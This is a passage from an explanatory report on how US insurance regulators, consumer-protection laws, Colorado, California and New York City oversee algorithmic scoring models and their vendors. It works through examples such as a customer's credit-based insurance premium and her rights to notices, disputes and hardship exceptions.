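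The July draft is broader in one respect. Its definition of a data vendor includes companies that supply pricing data to unlicensed firms, while the December definition covered organizations that deal with an insurer. The July definition therefore seems to cover a carmaker that sells driving records to a scoring company, as General Motors allegedly did, though the carmaker could decline to register.

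### Getting information from a vendor

A vendor that registers under the July draft promises to answer regulators' questions by set deadlines. It names its owners and responsible officers, describes how it checks its data and models, and lists the insurers that have bought them. Regulators can then request more detail, including validation results, a log of changes and "any fairness/bias testing results", though a vendor that has never tested for bias would have no such results to provide.

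The list of buyers may be the most useful part, because a regulator who finds a flaw in a roof score could see at once which other insurers in the state use it.

Vendors that stay out of the registry could still face demands for information. If an insurer uses a vendor's product, the insurer or the vendor must file it in whatever form the regulator requests, and a regulator who can't get the information may bar insurers from using the product in that state. The draft is somewhat inconsistent here, because it also promises to leave every state's filing requirements unchanged. A state that cannot now reject a rate for lack of information would probably need a new law before it could impose such a ban.

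Regulators may also hesitate to use this sanction over a late reply. The threat of losing every customer in a state gives a vendor a strong reason to cooperate, but carrying it out would force insurers to replace the score and recalculate their prices. Some policyholders would then pay more because of a vendor they had never heard of.

Each year, a senior leader at a registered vendor must attest that its controls work and that its products comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them. The vendor is poorly placed to promise legal compliance, because that depends partly on how each insurer uses the product. Suppose a vendor's score identifies homes that cost 10 percent more to insure. If one insurer gives those homes a relativity of 1.10 and another gives them 1.40, only the second insurer's price is likely to be unfairly discriminatory, even though both use the same score.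 Both drafts sensibly keep insurers responsible for complying with the law, regardless of the vendor's attestation.

Vendors have a similar problem with the duty to report material changes. Suppose an update to a roof score moves 5 percent of homes from "good" to "poor". On a $2,000 policy for one of those homes, an insurer with a relativity of 1.05 for poor roofs would charge $100 more, while an insurer with a relativity of 1.60 would charge $1,200 more. The vendor knows how many scores changed but may not know how each insurer uses them. A regulator would need both the vendor's notice and the insurers' calculations to judge whether the change was material.

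### The objections

Critics of the December draft questioned whether states had the authority to carry it out. ACLI, the trade association for life insurers, told the NAIC in a letter, *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026), that it knew of nothing in any state's insurance code that allowed such a registration system. AHIP, which represents health insurers, raised the same doubt in another letter and added that the confidentiality rules for examinations of insurers do not protect vendors.

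The July draft partly addresses this. States need less authority to run a voluntary registry, and the NAIC would share a vendor's confidential material only with states that can legally keep it secret. Regulators in other states would see less until their legislatures changed the law.

In its letter, ACLI also predicted that companies selling general-purpose technology might stop serving insurers, and that small insurers would struggle to persuade vendors to register. AHIP wanted an exemption for products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The American InsurTech Council, whose supporters include insurers and startups, argued that fixed costs would favor large vendors. If registration cost $200,000 a year, a vendor with $2 million in sales would spend 10 percent of its revenue on it, while one with $200 million would spend 0.1 percent. None of the three letters includes an estimate of the actual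 cost.

Among other exemptions, the council proposed one for vendors that serve several industries and get less than a quarter of their business from insurance. That would be a large loophole. GM's alleged sales of driving data, for example, were a tiny part of its revenue. More persuasively, the council noted that over half the states already let vendors file rating and underwriting models directly for personal policies, and suggested that the others do the same. Direct filing would save regulators work, though it would not reveal the models insurers use for claims or marketing.

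In March 2026 the regulators responsible for the draft still expected to keep the registration requirement but were willing to discuss narrowing it, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). By July they had made the system voluntary, as the life insurers' group ACLI had asked. ACLI had also wanted the system to cover models used in pricing, underwriting and claims, and to leave out data vendors. The regulators kept data vendors but dropped claims.

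The July draft's omission of claims models is serious because these models can affect whether a customer gets paid at all. The NAIC calls the draft the first phase of a broader framework, and claims may return in a later phase. The NAIC does not appear to have adopted the draft.

### Supervising the company

Regulators can also learn about purchased and unfiled models by asking an insurer how it controls all the models it uses. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, which each state's regulator can issue to insurers. The bulletin reminds insurers that insurance law applies to their decisions whether or not AI was involved, and it expects each insurer to have a written program of controls. The program should establish who is responsible for AI systems, how the company tests and monitors them, and how it chooses and supervises vendors. Controls should be stricter where mistakes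 would harm customers more.

A lawyer told regulators in June 2026 that 25 states had adopted the bulletin, according to minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). An NAIC representative had earlier said about half the states had adopted all or part of it, as Hilton (2026) reported in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*.

Because the bulletin interprets existing law, it gives states no new power over vendors. It encourages insurers to seek contracts that let them audit a vendor and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. But according to the NAIC's minutes, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators in August that it can be hard for insurers to get the right to test a vendor's system and to be told about important updates.

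The bulletin focuses on the "adverse consumer outcome", which it defines as a decision that harms a customer in a way that violates insurance standards. The outcomes an insurer must look for therefore depend on state law. If the law forbids only price differences that costs don't justify, a large racial gap in accurate prices would not be one, and an insurer could follow the bulletin closely without trying to reduce the gap.

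Colorado has gone further with a binding rule, Regulation 10-1-1. It took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and the state extended it to private passenger auto and health insurers in October 2025. The regulation covers external consumer data and the models that use it, and implements part of the state's 2021 statute on unfair discrimination. Insurers must have board oversight, a governance group drawn from different departments, an up-to-date inventory of data and models, and procedures for handling complaints and selecting vendors. They must also report on their compliance every year.

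Until Colorado decides how insurers should test for unfair discrimination, an insurer can show the state who is responsible for preventing it without showing whether its prices are unfairly discriminatory.

### The evaluation tool and its pilot

The NAIC spent much of 2026 testing questionnaires that examiners could use to check these controls. It first called them the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, then renamed them the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about their purpose. The supplement isn't a certification program, a rating system or a new law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. The version the NAIC prepared in August has four parts.

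| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems in each part of its business, and an inventory of models with the risk level of each |
| B | Its program of controls, described in a narrative or through a checklist |
| C | The version, vendor, limitations and testing of each high-risk model, and any action regulators have taken over it |
| D | The source and use of 24 kinds of data, from aerial images to social media |

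An examiner who learns from Exhibit A that a company uses little AI can stop there. The August version treats generalized linear models as a kind of machine learning and counts them separately, so an insurer can't omit its main rating model by arguing that it's just ordinary statistics.

Twelve states took part in the pilot: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. It began in March and was due to run through September. Each state could change the questions. Some states added them to an examination they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. According to the NAIC, by June 1 at least one state had reached Exhibit C, and others had sent nothing because they were waiting for an examination to begin.

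The consequences of answering also differed. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Request* warned insurers that participation could be mandatory in some states and that their answers might affect later examinations. It also reported that some regulators had promised not to use the pilot to check compliance. An insurer with that promise has less reason to be guarded than one under examination. The variety helped regulators learn where the questions were useful, but it makes the answers hard to compare across states.

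A more basic weakness of Exhibit C is that the insurer decides which of its models are high-risk. Regulators acknowledged this in an early plan, the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), and noted that they could ask how the company had reached its decisions. The inventory in the August version should help. It includes models that the company ranks as low-risk, and the company must rank them by the danger they would pose without any controls, so it can't rank a model as low-risk just because an employee checks its output.

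The supplement's treatment of materiality could still hide harm to customers. It borrows the term from financial examinations, where an amount is material if it would influence an examiner's view of the insurer's finances. If a faulty model overcharged 2,000 customers by $300 each, the $600,000 total would hardly matter to an insurer with billions of dollars in assets, but $300 could matter a great deal to a customer. Exhibit A counts models that affect customers separately from those with a material financial effect, but in Exhibit C, insurers are supposed to consider materiality when they decide which models are high-risk. Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik, a lawyer on the June panel, said companies' questions made her wonder whether a single tool could serve both financial examinations and consumer protection.

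The NAIC planned two more rounds of public comment and hoped to adopt a final version of the supplement at its fall meeting. Its tentative agenda, *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026), lists the meeting for November 14 to 17 in Dallas. It is not clear whether members adopted the supplement there.

### What governance documents can show

Reviewing a company's controls and reviewing its model answer different questions.

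| Question | Governance documents | The model and its data |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does the insurer use, including for claims and marketing? | Yes, if the inventory is complete | Only the models that regulators already know about |
| Who approved a model, and who can stop it? | Yes | No |
| Do price differences match expected losses? | Only if they include the results of a sound test | Yes |
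| Do protected groups pay more? | Only if they include the results of a sound test | Yes, with data on group membership |
| What did the company do when a model went wrong? | Yes, if they include records of decisions | Partly, by comparing versions |

In Nevada's example, a rating plan has a relativity of 5.0 for missing foreclosure records. An insurer with such a plan could still have an active board committee, a complete model inventory and a recent test date for every model. A reviewer who read only the records of those controls might never suspect a problem that they could find in minutes by reading the rating plan.

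Written policies can also be misleading about what a company does. Imsirovic told regulators that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice. Suppose two insurers both require a review when actual claims exceed a model's predictions by 10 percent, and claims at each exceed them by 20 percent. One insurer corrects the model within a month, while the other holds a meeting, records the problem and changes nothing. To tell them apart, an examiner would have to ask what each insurer did after claims passed the 10 percent threshold.

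Imsirovic suggested looking for cases in which a person challenged a model's result, changed it or stopped the process. Insurers most consistently told him that a human was "in the loop", but he had not seen much documentation. An examiner could test that claim by asking how often employees overrode the model. If they reviewed 10,000 recommendations and changed three, the model may be excellent, or the employees may be approving whatever it recommends. The examiner could find out which by checking a sample of the approved recommendations.

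Governance records are more useful than a model review for finding changes in how a company uses a model. An insurer might introduce a claims model to help employees and later let it deny claims by itself. The formula would be the same, but mistakes that employees used to catch would now reach customers. Imsirovic argued that approving a model may not be the same as approving how a company deploys it. He cited the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that models performed 59 percent better on simulated cyberattacks with ten times as much computing power and no retraining.

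An examiner can combine the two kinds of review by using the inventory to choose models for closer study. The selection should include some that the company considers low-risk. Suppose an insurer labels 200 models low-risk, and 10 of them deserve a higher label. An examiner who looks only at the models labeled high-risk will miss all 10, but one who also picks 20 of the 200 at random has about a 66 percent chance of including at least one of them.

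## Telling people about a score and letting them contest it

Examiners can study a model without hearing from anyone it scores. The people scored also have some rights, mainly to learn that their credit record raised their price and to correct errors in that record.

Suppose a customer named Ruth would pay $900 a year for auto insurance without any credit factor. Her credit-based insurance score has a relativity of 0.90, so she pays $810. At renewal, the insurer checks her credit again and finds a lower score with a relativity of 1.20, which raises her premium to $1,080. Ruth has missed a card payment since the last check. Her credit report also contains a debt collector's entry for a gym bill that belongs to someone with a similar name.

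### The adverse-action notice

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an insurer must notify a customer when information in a consumer report leads it to take an adverse action, which means raising her premium, refusing or canceling her coverage, or offering worse terms. According to the FTC's guidance for insurers, the notice is required even if the report played only a small part in the decision. Consumer reports can cover much more than credit, and the guidance mentions driving records, medical conditions, criminal activity and dangerous sports.

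The U.S. Code requires the notice to state which credit bureau supplied Ruth's report, that she can get a free copy by asking within 60 days, and that she can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it. The notice must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give her the specific reasons for it.

The notice may not include her insurance score. The act requires insurers to disclose a "credit score", but defines that as a score lenders use to predict behavior such as default. An insurance score predicts claims, so on a literal reading the requirement doesn't cover it.

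### Which prices count as an increase

Ruth's premium went up, so her insurer clearly owes her a notice. The duty is less clear for new customers, who have no earlier price for comparison. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007). Safeco had sent new customers no notices, reasoning that a first price can't be an increase. GEICO had sent one only if the applicant would have paid less with a "neutral" score, calculated without credit history. Ajene Edo, a GEICO customer, sued because a better score would have lowered his price, although a neutral score would not have.

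The Court ruled that a first price can count as an increase if it is higher than the applicant would have paid had the insurer ignored credit. At renewal, the comparison is with the customer's previous price. Here is how the rule would apply to four customers who, like Ruth, would pay $900 without a credit factor. The best score has a relativity of 0.80, and nothing else about their policies changes.

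| Customer | Premium | Does the insurer owe a notice? |
|---|---|---|
| New, relativity 1.20 | $1,080 | Yes |
| New, relativity 0.95 | $855 | No |
| Renewing, relativity rises from 0.80 to 0.95 | $720 to $855 | Yes |
| Renewing, relativity stays at 1.20 | $1,080 | No |

If an error in the second customer's credit report kept her from getting the best score, it costs her $135 a year, and no notice will prompt her to look for it. The Court acknowledged this loophole but said it did not know how often this would happen. The federal government had wanted insurers to notify everyone who would have paid less with the best possible score. The Court replied that notices would then become so common that people would treat them like junk mail.

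In the FTC's auto insurance data, using credit scores raised predicted costs for 41 percent of customers, so even the Court's rule could require notices for about two in five new customers. The government's rule would have required them for nearly everyone outside the best price tier.

An insurer that negligently fails to send a notice must compensate the customer for any actual harm. If the failure is willful, the customer can instead collect $100 to $1,000 without proving harm, and possibly punitive damages as well. The Supreme Court held that "willful" includes reckless violations but found that Safeco had not been reckless, because the statute was unclear and no appeals court had yet interpreted it.

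### How a score produces reasons

Under federal law, Ruth learns where to look for an error, but the insurer does not have to explain what in her report counted against her. Many states require that explanation under laws based on NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2025), which the legislators' group first adopted in 2002. The insurer must describe up to four factors that most influenced the decision, and a phrase such as "poor credit history" is not specific enough.

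A common way to find the reasons for a score is to compare the customer's points for each item with the most she could have earned. Suppose Ruth's insurer uses a simple score with a maximum of 750. Scores of 600 or more have a relativity of 0.90, scores of 525 to 599 have 1.00, and scores of 450 to 524 have 1.20.

| Item | Ruth's points | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 110 | 190 | 80 |
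| Debts in collection | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Share of card limits in use | 95 | 150 | 55 |
| Age of oldest account | 70 | 110 | 40 |
| Recently opened accounts | 65 | 90 | 25 |
| Mix of account types | 75 | 90 | 15 |
| Total | 475 | 750 | 275 |

The insurer reports the first four items as its reasons. They explain why Ruth's score is below 750, but not why it fell. At the last check she had 605 points. Since then she has lost 80 for the late payment and 60 for the collection entry, and gained 10 because her oldest account is older. Her card use has not changed. So two of the four reasons, her card use and the age of her oldest account, had nothing to do with her premium increase.

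The reasons also don't show her what to change. If she pays down her cards and gains 30 points, her score rises to 505, which is in the same band, so her premium stays at $1,080. She can only wait for her oldest account to age. If she moves her card debt to a new card, she may gain points for using a smaller share of her credit limits but lose points for opening an account.

More complicated scores make this worse, because the effect of one item can depend on another. Imagine a score that subtracts 140 points for a late payment or a debt in collection, but no more for having both. Removing only one of them wouldn't raise Ruth's score, and it's unclear which one the insurer should give as the reason.

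Advice that works with one insurer may also fail with another. *Understanding How Insurance Companies Use Credit Information*, from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, warns that companies use different factors and weights, and that a score can depend on which of the three national bureaus supplied the data. Ruth might save more by getting other quotes than by trying to improve her score.

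The model act does little to improve the wording of the reasons. It automatically accepts standardized explanations from credit bureaus and other vendors, so an insurer can comply by passing along a vendor's phrase that its customers don't understand.

### Correcting the record

Ruth orders her report, sees that the gym bill isn't hers, and disputes it with the bureau. If the bureau agrees, her score rises 60 points to 535. The relativity falls to 1.00 and her premium falls to $900, which saves her $180 a year.

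Under NCOIL's model act, an insurer must recalculate a customer's price within 30 days of learning from her or the credit bureau that her credit information has been corrected. It must also refund what she overpaid during the last 12 months or the policy period, whichever is shorter. If the error had added $180 a year to her premium for three years, she would have overpaid $540 but could get back at most $180, or $90 with a six-month policy. The rule covers only current customers, so someone who left because of the surcharge gets no refund.

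The act also protects people whose credit improves without any dispute. Insurers must generally update credit information at least every 36 months, and a customer can ask for a new check at her annual renewal. Someone who doesn't know to ask could pay a higher premium because of an old credit problem for up to three years.

### People with no credit history

Customers with no credit history have no record to correct. The model act lets an insurer treat their credit as neutral, leave credit out of their price, or use another treatment that the commissioner approves after seeing evidence that missing credit information is related to risk. Washington allows the third option, and its Office of the Insurance Commissioner tells customers that insurers can use a missing history to set a premium if they have submitted data linking it to claims. The office also suggests that customers check that the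 insurer has the right name, address, birth date and Social Security number, since a failed search can look the same as an empty record.

The model act lets each insurer define "neutral", so the term offers less protection than it suggests. Pennsylvania's regulator showed with other kinds of missing data that a relativity of 1.00 can still be a surcharge if most customers get a discount.

The act also bars insurers from counting certain items against anyone, including medical debts in collection if the credit report identifies them as medical. An insurer may not penalize a customer solely for lacking a credit card account.

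### Exceptions for hardship

Suppose Ruth missed her card payment because she was seriously ill. The entry is accurate, so she has nothing to dispute, but the model act tells insurers to make "reasonable exceptions" on written request when certain events have directly affected a customer's credit. These include:

- a declared catastrophe
- serious illness or injury, including that of an immediate family member
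- the death of a spouse, child or parent
- divorce, or an involuntary interruption of alimony or support payments
- identity theft
- involuntary job loss lasting at least three months
- military deployment overseas.

If the insurer ignores the late payment as well as the false collection entry, Ruth's score rises to 615 and she pays $810 again. But "reasonable" has no fixed meaning, so the insurer could offer her less relief. It may also demand independent proof of the illness and of its effect on her credit, and may reject requests made more than 60 days after the application or renewal. Being out of work for ten weeks isn't on the list of events, although insurers can add their own.

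At first these exceptions were only a drafting note, which carries less weight than the model's text. NCOIL moved them into the main text in July 2009, during the economic crisis, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2009). By then 26 states had adopted the model. State versions can be weaker. Illinois's *Public Act 094-0245*, for example, requires an insurer only to "review and consider" an exception after receiving a signed explanation.

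When an insurer grants an exception, two customers with identical credit reports can pay different prices. This would ordinarily raise a question of unfair discrimination, but under the model act, granting an exception doesn't violate rating law. The act requires no evidence about claims, which fits the concern for deserving customers that Kiviat found among policymakers.

### Washington's rule on premium increases

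Credit notices explain only one part of a price. Washington began requiring insurers to explain any increase in a home or auto premium at renewal, whatever the cause, after its temporary ban on credit scoring exposed how poor insurers' explanations could be. The *Concise Explanatory Statement* (2023) from the state's Office of the Insurance Commissioner describes several complaints. One insurer blamed a 28 percent increase entirely on the ban, which accounted for only 7.5 percent of the total increase. Another blamed credit rules for a $554 increase that came almost entirely from a general rate revision, an added vehicle and a switch to monthly payments. One company told a customer whose premium had risen 39 percent that thousands of things affect rates and that no one there could look up the details.

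These cases show that an insurer can confidently give a customer a false explanation. They don't show how often this happens, because the office chose them to justify a new rule. According to the office's *Hundreds of consumers call us when their premium goes up*, some insurers didn't know the correct explanation because their formulas were too complex or their computer systems couldn't produce a clear answer.

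PIA Western Alliance's *Washington — Premium Change Transparency (R 2024-07)* (2026) reported that the rule started in 2024 and that the office adopted a slower schedule for the rest of it on July 2, 2026. The table follows the text in the office's May proposal, *Premium change transparency* (2026).

| Starting | What insurers must do |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Explain an increase in plain language within 20 days of a written request |
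| November 2026 | Provide an email address for requests and a clearer statement of the right to ask |
| March 2027 | Name up to three primary factors on request, without having to give amounts |
| January 2029 | Explain increases of 10 percent or more automatically, at least 20 days before renewal, with the dollar or percentage effect of each primary factor |

The last stage was originally due in June 2027. Oregon has copied the basic idea. Since September 2026, a rule from the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation (2026) has required the state's insurers to explain an increase on written request, naming one to four factors.

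The 2029 requirement raises a mathematical problem: the factors in a premium multiply, so the share of an increase attributed to each one depends on the order of calculation. Suppose Ruth's insurer raises its base rate by 10 percent in the same year that her credit relativity goes from 0.90 to 1.20. Her premium rises from $810 to $1,188, an increase of $378. If the insurer calculates the credit change first, credit adds $270 and the base rate adds $108. If it calculates the base rate change first, the base rate adds $81 and credit adds $297. Both answers are correct, so regulators would need to choose one method if they wanted customers to be able to compare different insurers' explanations.

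The 10 percent threshold also leaves a gap. A customer with a six-month policy could have two 9 percent increases in a year, almost 19 percent in all, without receiving an automatic explanation.

NAMIC and NWIC, two insurance trade groups, objected that most customers don't want detailed pricing information and wouldn't know how to use it. That is a fair criticism of the large actuarial tables some insurers had been sending. It is less persuasive against a short list of reasons, because the commissioner's office found that clear explanations had helped some customers discover that their insurer had wrongly removed a discount or charged for coverage they hadn't requested.

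### Whether people use these rights

Errors are common enough to make the right to dispute them valuable. The National Consumer Law Center's *Mission Creep* (2022) cites an FTC study that found verified errors in the credit reports of 20 percent of consumers. Many of those errors would not affect an insurance price, because a small change in a score often leaves the relativity the same, as Ruth's bands show.

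There is less evidence about how many insurance customers act on a notice. United Policyholders' *Credit Scoring in Insurance* (2021), a consumer group's guide, warns that the notices arrive with other policy papers and can be hard to identify because insurers avoid the word "adverse". The Supreme Court cited no data for its prediction that people would ignore frequent notices, though the prediction was plausible. No one seems to have published figures on how many customers receive an adverse-action notice, order their report, win a dispute and get a refund.

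Washington's experience suggests that people pay attention to an explanation when it comes with a higher bill. After the state banned credit scoring in March 2021, many insurers sent customers notices about their new premiums. The commissioner's office received 14 inquiries and complaints that mentioned credit in February and 925 in September. Some of those customers might have contacted the office even without a notice, because of the price or news about the ban.

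A better test would be how many people ask for an explanation when their insurer tells them they can. In its *Premium Change Transparency Survey*, the office asked insurers for that number for June 2024 through February 2025. The office later cited such data when it proposed delaying the rule's final stage, but it didn't include the count in its notice.

### What one customer's record cannot show

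Even a customer who uses all of these rights learns only about her own case. Suppose claims data support a relativity of 1.10 for Ruth's original score band, but the insurer uses 1.20. Everyone in the band who would pay $900 without a credit factor pays $90 too much. Their credit reports could still be accurate, and the reasons the insurer gave them could be true. To find the error, Ruth would need claims data from thousands of other customers.

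A list of reasons given to one customer also doesn't show differences between groups. A Black customer and a white customer could each receive an accurate list, and neither could learn from it that Black customers pay more on average, or whether Black customers' losses justify the difference.

Individual complaints can still lead a regulator to a wider problem. Washington's staff discovered the false explanations by asking insurers to break down individual customers' premiums, one after another. But people complain about what they notice, usually a price increase, so a customer whose discount should have been larger has little reason to call.

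## What the law already requires of scores outside insurance

An insurance commissioner can collect the claims data that Ruth can't see and find out whether everyone in her score band pays too much. Someone who loses a job, an apartment or a loan because of a score usually has no such official to turn to. Laws in the United States and Europe do restrict these scores, but most apply only after companies have started using them.

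### Four kinds of score under federal law

The table outlines the main federal rules in the United States.

| Use of the score | Review before use | What the law requires | Who can see the model | What officials can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | None, except for scores on many mortgages | No use of race, sex and other listed traits; specific reasons for a refusal | Examiners, at lenders they supervise | A supervised lender's practice |
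| Hiring | None | A tool that screens out a protected group must be job-related | Investigators, and people who sue | Little without a court or the employer's agreement |
| Renting | None | Reasonable steps to keep records accurate; no unlawful discrimination | Investigators, and people who sue | Usually little without a court or a settlement |
| Public benefits | Whatever the agency chooses to do | Notice and a chance to be heard | The agency, unless the vendor keeps the model secret | The agency can drop the score; a court can halt it |

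Lending rules come closest to insurance regulation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's regulations, a lender may use age in a scoring system only if the system is statistically sound and doesn't count old age against the applicant. But the lender keeps the evidence itself, and an examiner may never ask for it. Mortgages are a partial exception because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, must test a credit score before relying on it and get their federal regulator's approval for the choice. A car lender can adopt a new score without anyone's approval.

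A rejected job applicant must show that a hiring tool screens out a protected group before the employer has to show that the tool is related to the job. The applicant rarely has data on other applicants, so the employer may never have to produce its evidence.

Tenant-screening companies, like credit bureaus, fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so renters get adverse-action notices and can dispute errors. But the act governs the records, and a company can comply with it while selling a score that doesn't help predict whether a tenant will pay rent. Renters in Massachusetts sued one such company, SafeRent, in 2022, arguing that its score harmed Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers. In a 2024 settlement, SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an outside expert validated the score. The case took more than two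 years and the settlement bound only SafeRent, whereas an insurance commissioner with prior-approval authority could get a similar result by rejecting a filing.

For public benefits, the main protection is the constitutional right to notice and a hearing. That right can offer little protection when a system makes mistakes on a large scale, as happened at Michigan's unemployment agency. The agency let software decide fraud cases from 2013 to 2015, and when the state later reviewed about 22,000 of those decisions, it found that 93 percent were wrong. The people accused had a right to appeal, but many missed the deadline or never saw the notice. No one had checked the system's error rate before the agency turned it on.

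### Federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal officials have also become less willing to look for gaps between groups. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the main lending regulations, proposed removing disparate impact from them and declaring that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover it.

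Under that reading, a lender whose score led it to reject Black applicants twice as often as white applicants would violate the act only if it intended to discriminate or deliberately used a stand-in for race. It would not have to explain the gap or look for a less discriminatory score.

The president's order can't change a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers it too. Renters and mortgage applicants can still sue, but they now have less help from the agencies that could demand a company's data.

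Rohit Chopra, who used to run the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and now heads California's consumer agency, had little confidence that federal regulators would act against AI companies that misuse consumer data, according to *California Consumer Watchdog Chief Says AI Companies That Violate State Rules* (Schroeder, 2026). He expects the states to act instead.

### Colorado's general AI law

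Colorado was the first state to try a broad law on these decisions. Its 2024 act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess their systems every year and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general. The act never took effect. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) recounts the delays, failed amendments and federal lawsuit that came before the governor signed a narrower replacement on May 14, 2026. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

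The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education, health care, insurance and public benefits in which a system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A company must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system, and can do so with a prominent public notice. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain what part the system played and how to ask for more information.

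The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the system. But the right to correction does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A renter can correct a screening report that lists someone else's eviction as hers, but she has no right to correct a score that gives her own eviction three times the weight it deserves.

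The law gives people less protection against higher prices than against refusals. Suppose two people borrow $20,000 for five years, one at 9 percent and the other, because of a score, at 11 percent. The second pays about $1,180 more in interest. Colorado's notice requirement applies only if the worse terms are likely to limit or effectively deny access to the loan, so this borrower might never get an explanation under that law. Federal law, by contrast, requires an insurer to notify a customer who pays more because of her credit report, even if she can easily afford the premium.

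The act also exempts activities related to fraud prevention technology, and this exemption seems broad enough to cover some systems that flag benefit claims for fraud. It defines the companies it regulates as persons "doing business in Colorado", which clearly includes a contractor but may not include a state agency running its own software.

Vendors must give their customers a description of the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and tell them about important updates, but they don't have to send any of this to the state. If a court finds unlawful discrimination, it divides fault between the vendor and the company using the system, and a contract can't shift either one's share to the other. This provision is stronger than anything in the insurance regulators' plan for vendors.

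Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, he must usually offer a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department already has consumer protection lawyers, so its total capacity is larger. Still, California's insurance department estimated that it would need 14 people to oversee telematics alone.

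Insurers subject to Colorado's 2021 statute on unfair discrimination count as complying with the new act in their insurance business, though not in their hiring. The act also lets the insurance commissioner write new rules on notices to customers.

The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses get at least 12 months after the final rules. He objected that the department had offered only a statement that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". He has a point that such a statement doesn't bind anyone. It also suggests that ordinary failures, such as a vague notice, may go unpunished at first. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organizations pressed for stronger rules in the same proceeding.

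### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect for existing systems on the same day as Colorado's law. They cover fewer companies and systems but give people more information (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Size of company | Any, including nonprofits | Annual revenue above about $28 million, data on 100,000 or more consumers or households, or most revenue from selling or sharing data |
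| Role of the system | More than a trivial factor in the decision | Replaces human decision-making |
| Insurance and public benefits | Covered | Not covered |
| Worse prices or terms | Covered if they limit access | Not covered |
| What the person can learn | The system's role, and the types and sources of data | How the system used the person's data, and its actual output |
| Challenge | Correction and human review | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |

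The second row matters most. Suppose an employer's software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter interviews the top 20. If the recruiter understands the ranking, considers other information and has the authority to change it, California doesn't count the software as an automated decision system. Colorado does count it, because the ranking helped determine who got an interview. A California company can therefore avoid the rules by assigning a qualified employee to each decision. That may improve the decisions, or the employee may approve whatever the software recommends.

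People covered in California can see the output itself, which Ruth's insurer didn't have to show her. But a hiring tool can be exempt from the opt-out if the employer uses it only to assess how well applicants would perform and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The employer first decides whether its tool meets these conditions, and a regulator learns of a mistake only by investigating.

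### New York City's test of disclosure

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required an employer that uses certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare their results by sex, race and ethnicity each year. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates who live in the city.

The audit has no passing score. Suppose a tool advances 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women. The employer must publish a ratio of 0.50, far below the common warning level of 0.80, but Local Law 144 lets it keep using the tool. Bad publicity or the threat of a discrimination suit is supposed to make the employer change it, but that only works if employers publish.

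Few employers publish their audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with poor results has a reason to decide that it doesn't, since a published ratio of 0.50 could help a rejected applicant's lawyer, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

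The state comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, provides more direct evidence of violations. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

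Two complaints are weak evidence that the tools work well. A candidate who never got a notice wouldn't know that a tool had rejected her, so the employers who ignored the law most were the least likely to attract a complaint. Insurance regulators with prior-approval authority avoid this problem because insurers must seek their approval first.

The city combined disclosure with a narrow definition, small fines and passive enforcement, so these results don't prove that disclosure always fails. A law without those weaknesses might do better, but Colorado's law shares some of them, including reliance on companies to recognize that they are covered.

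### Federal attempts to override state laws

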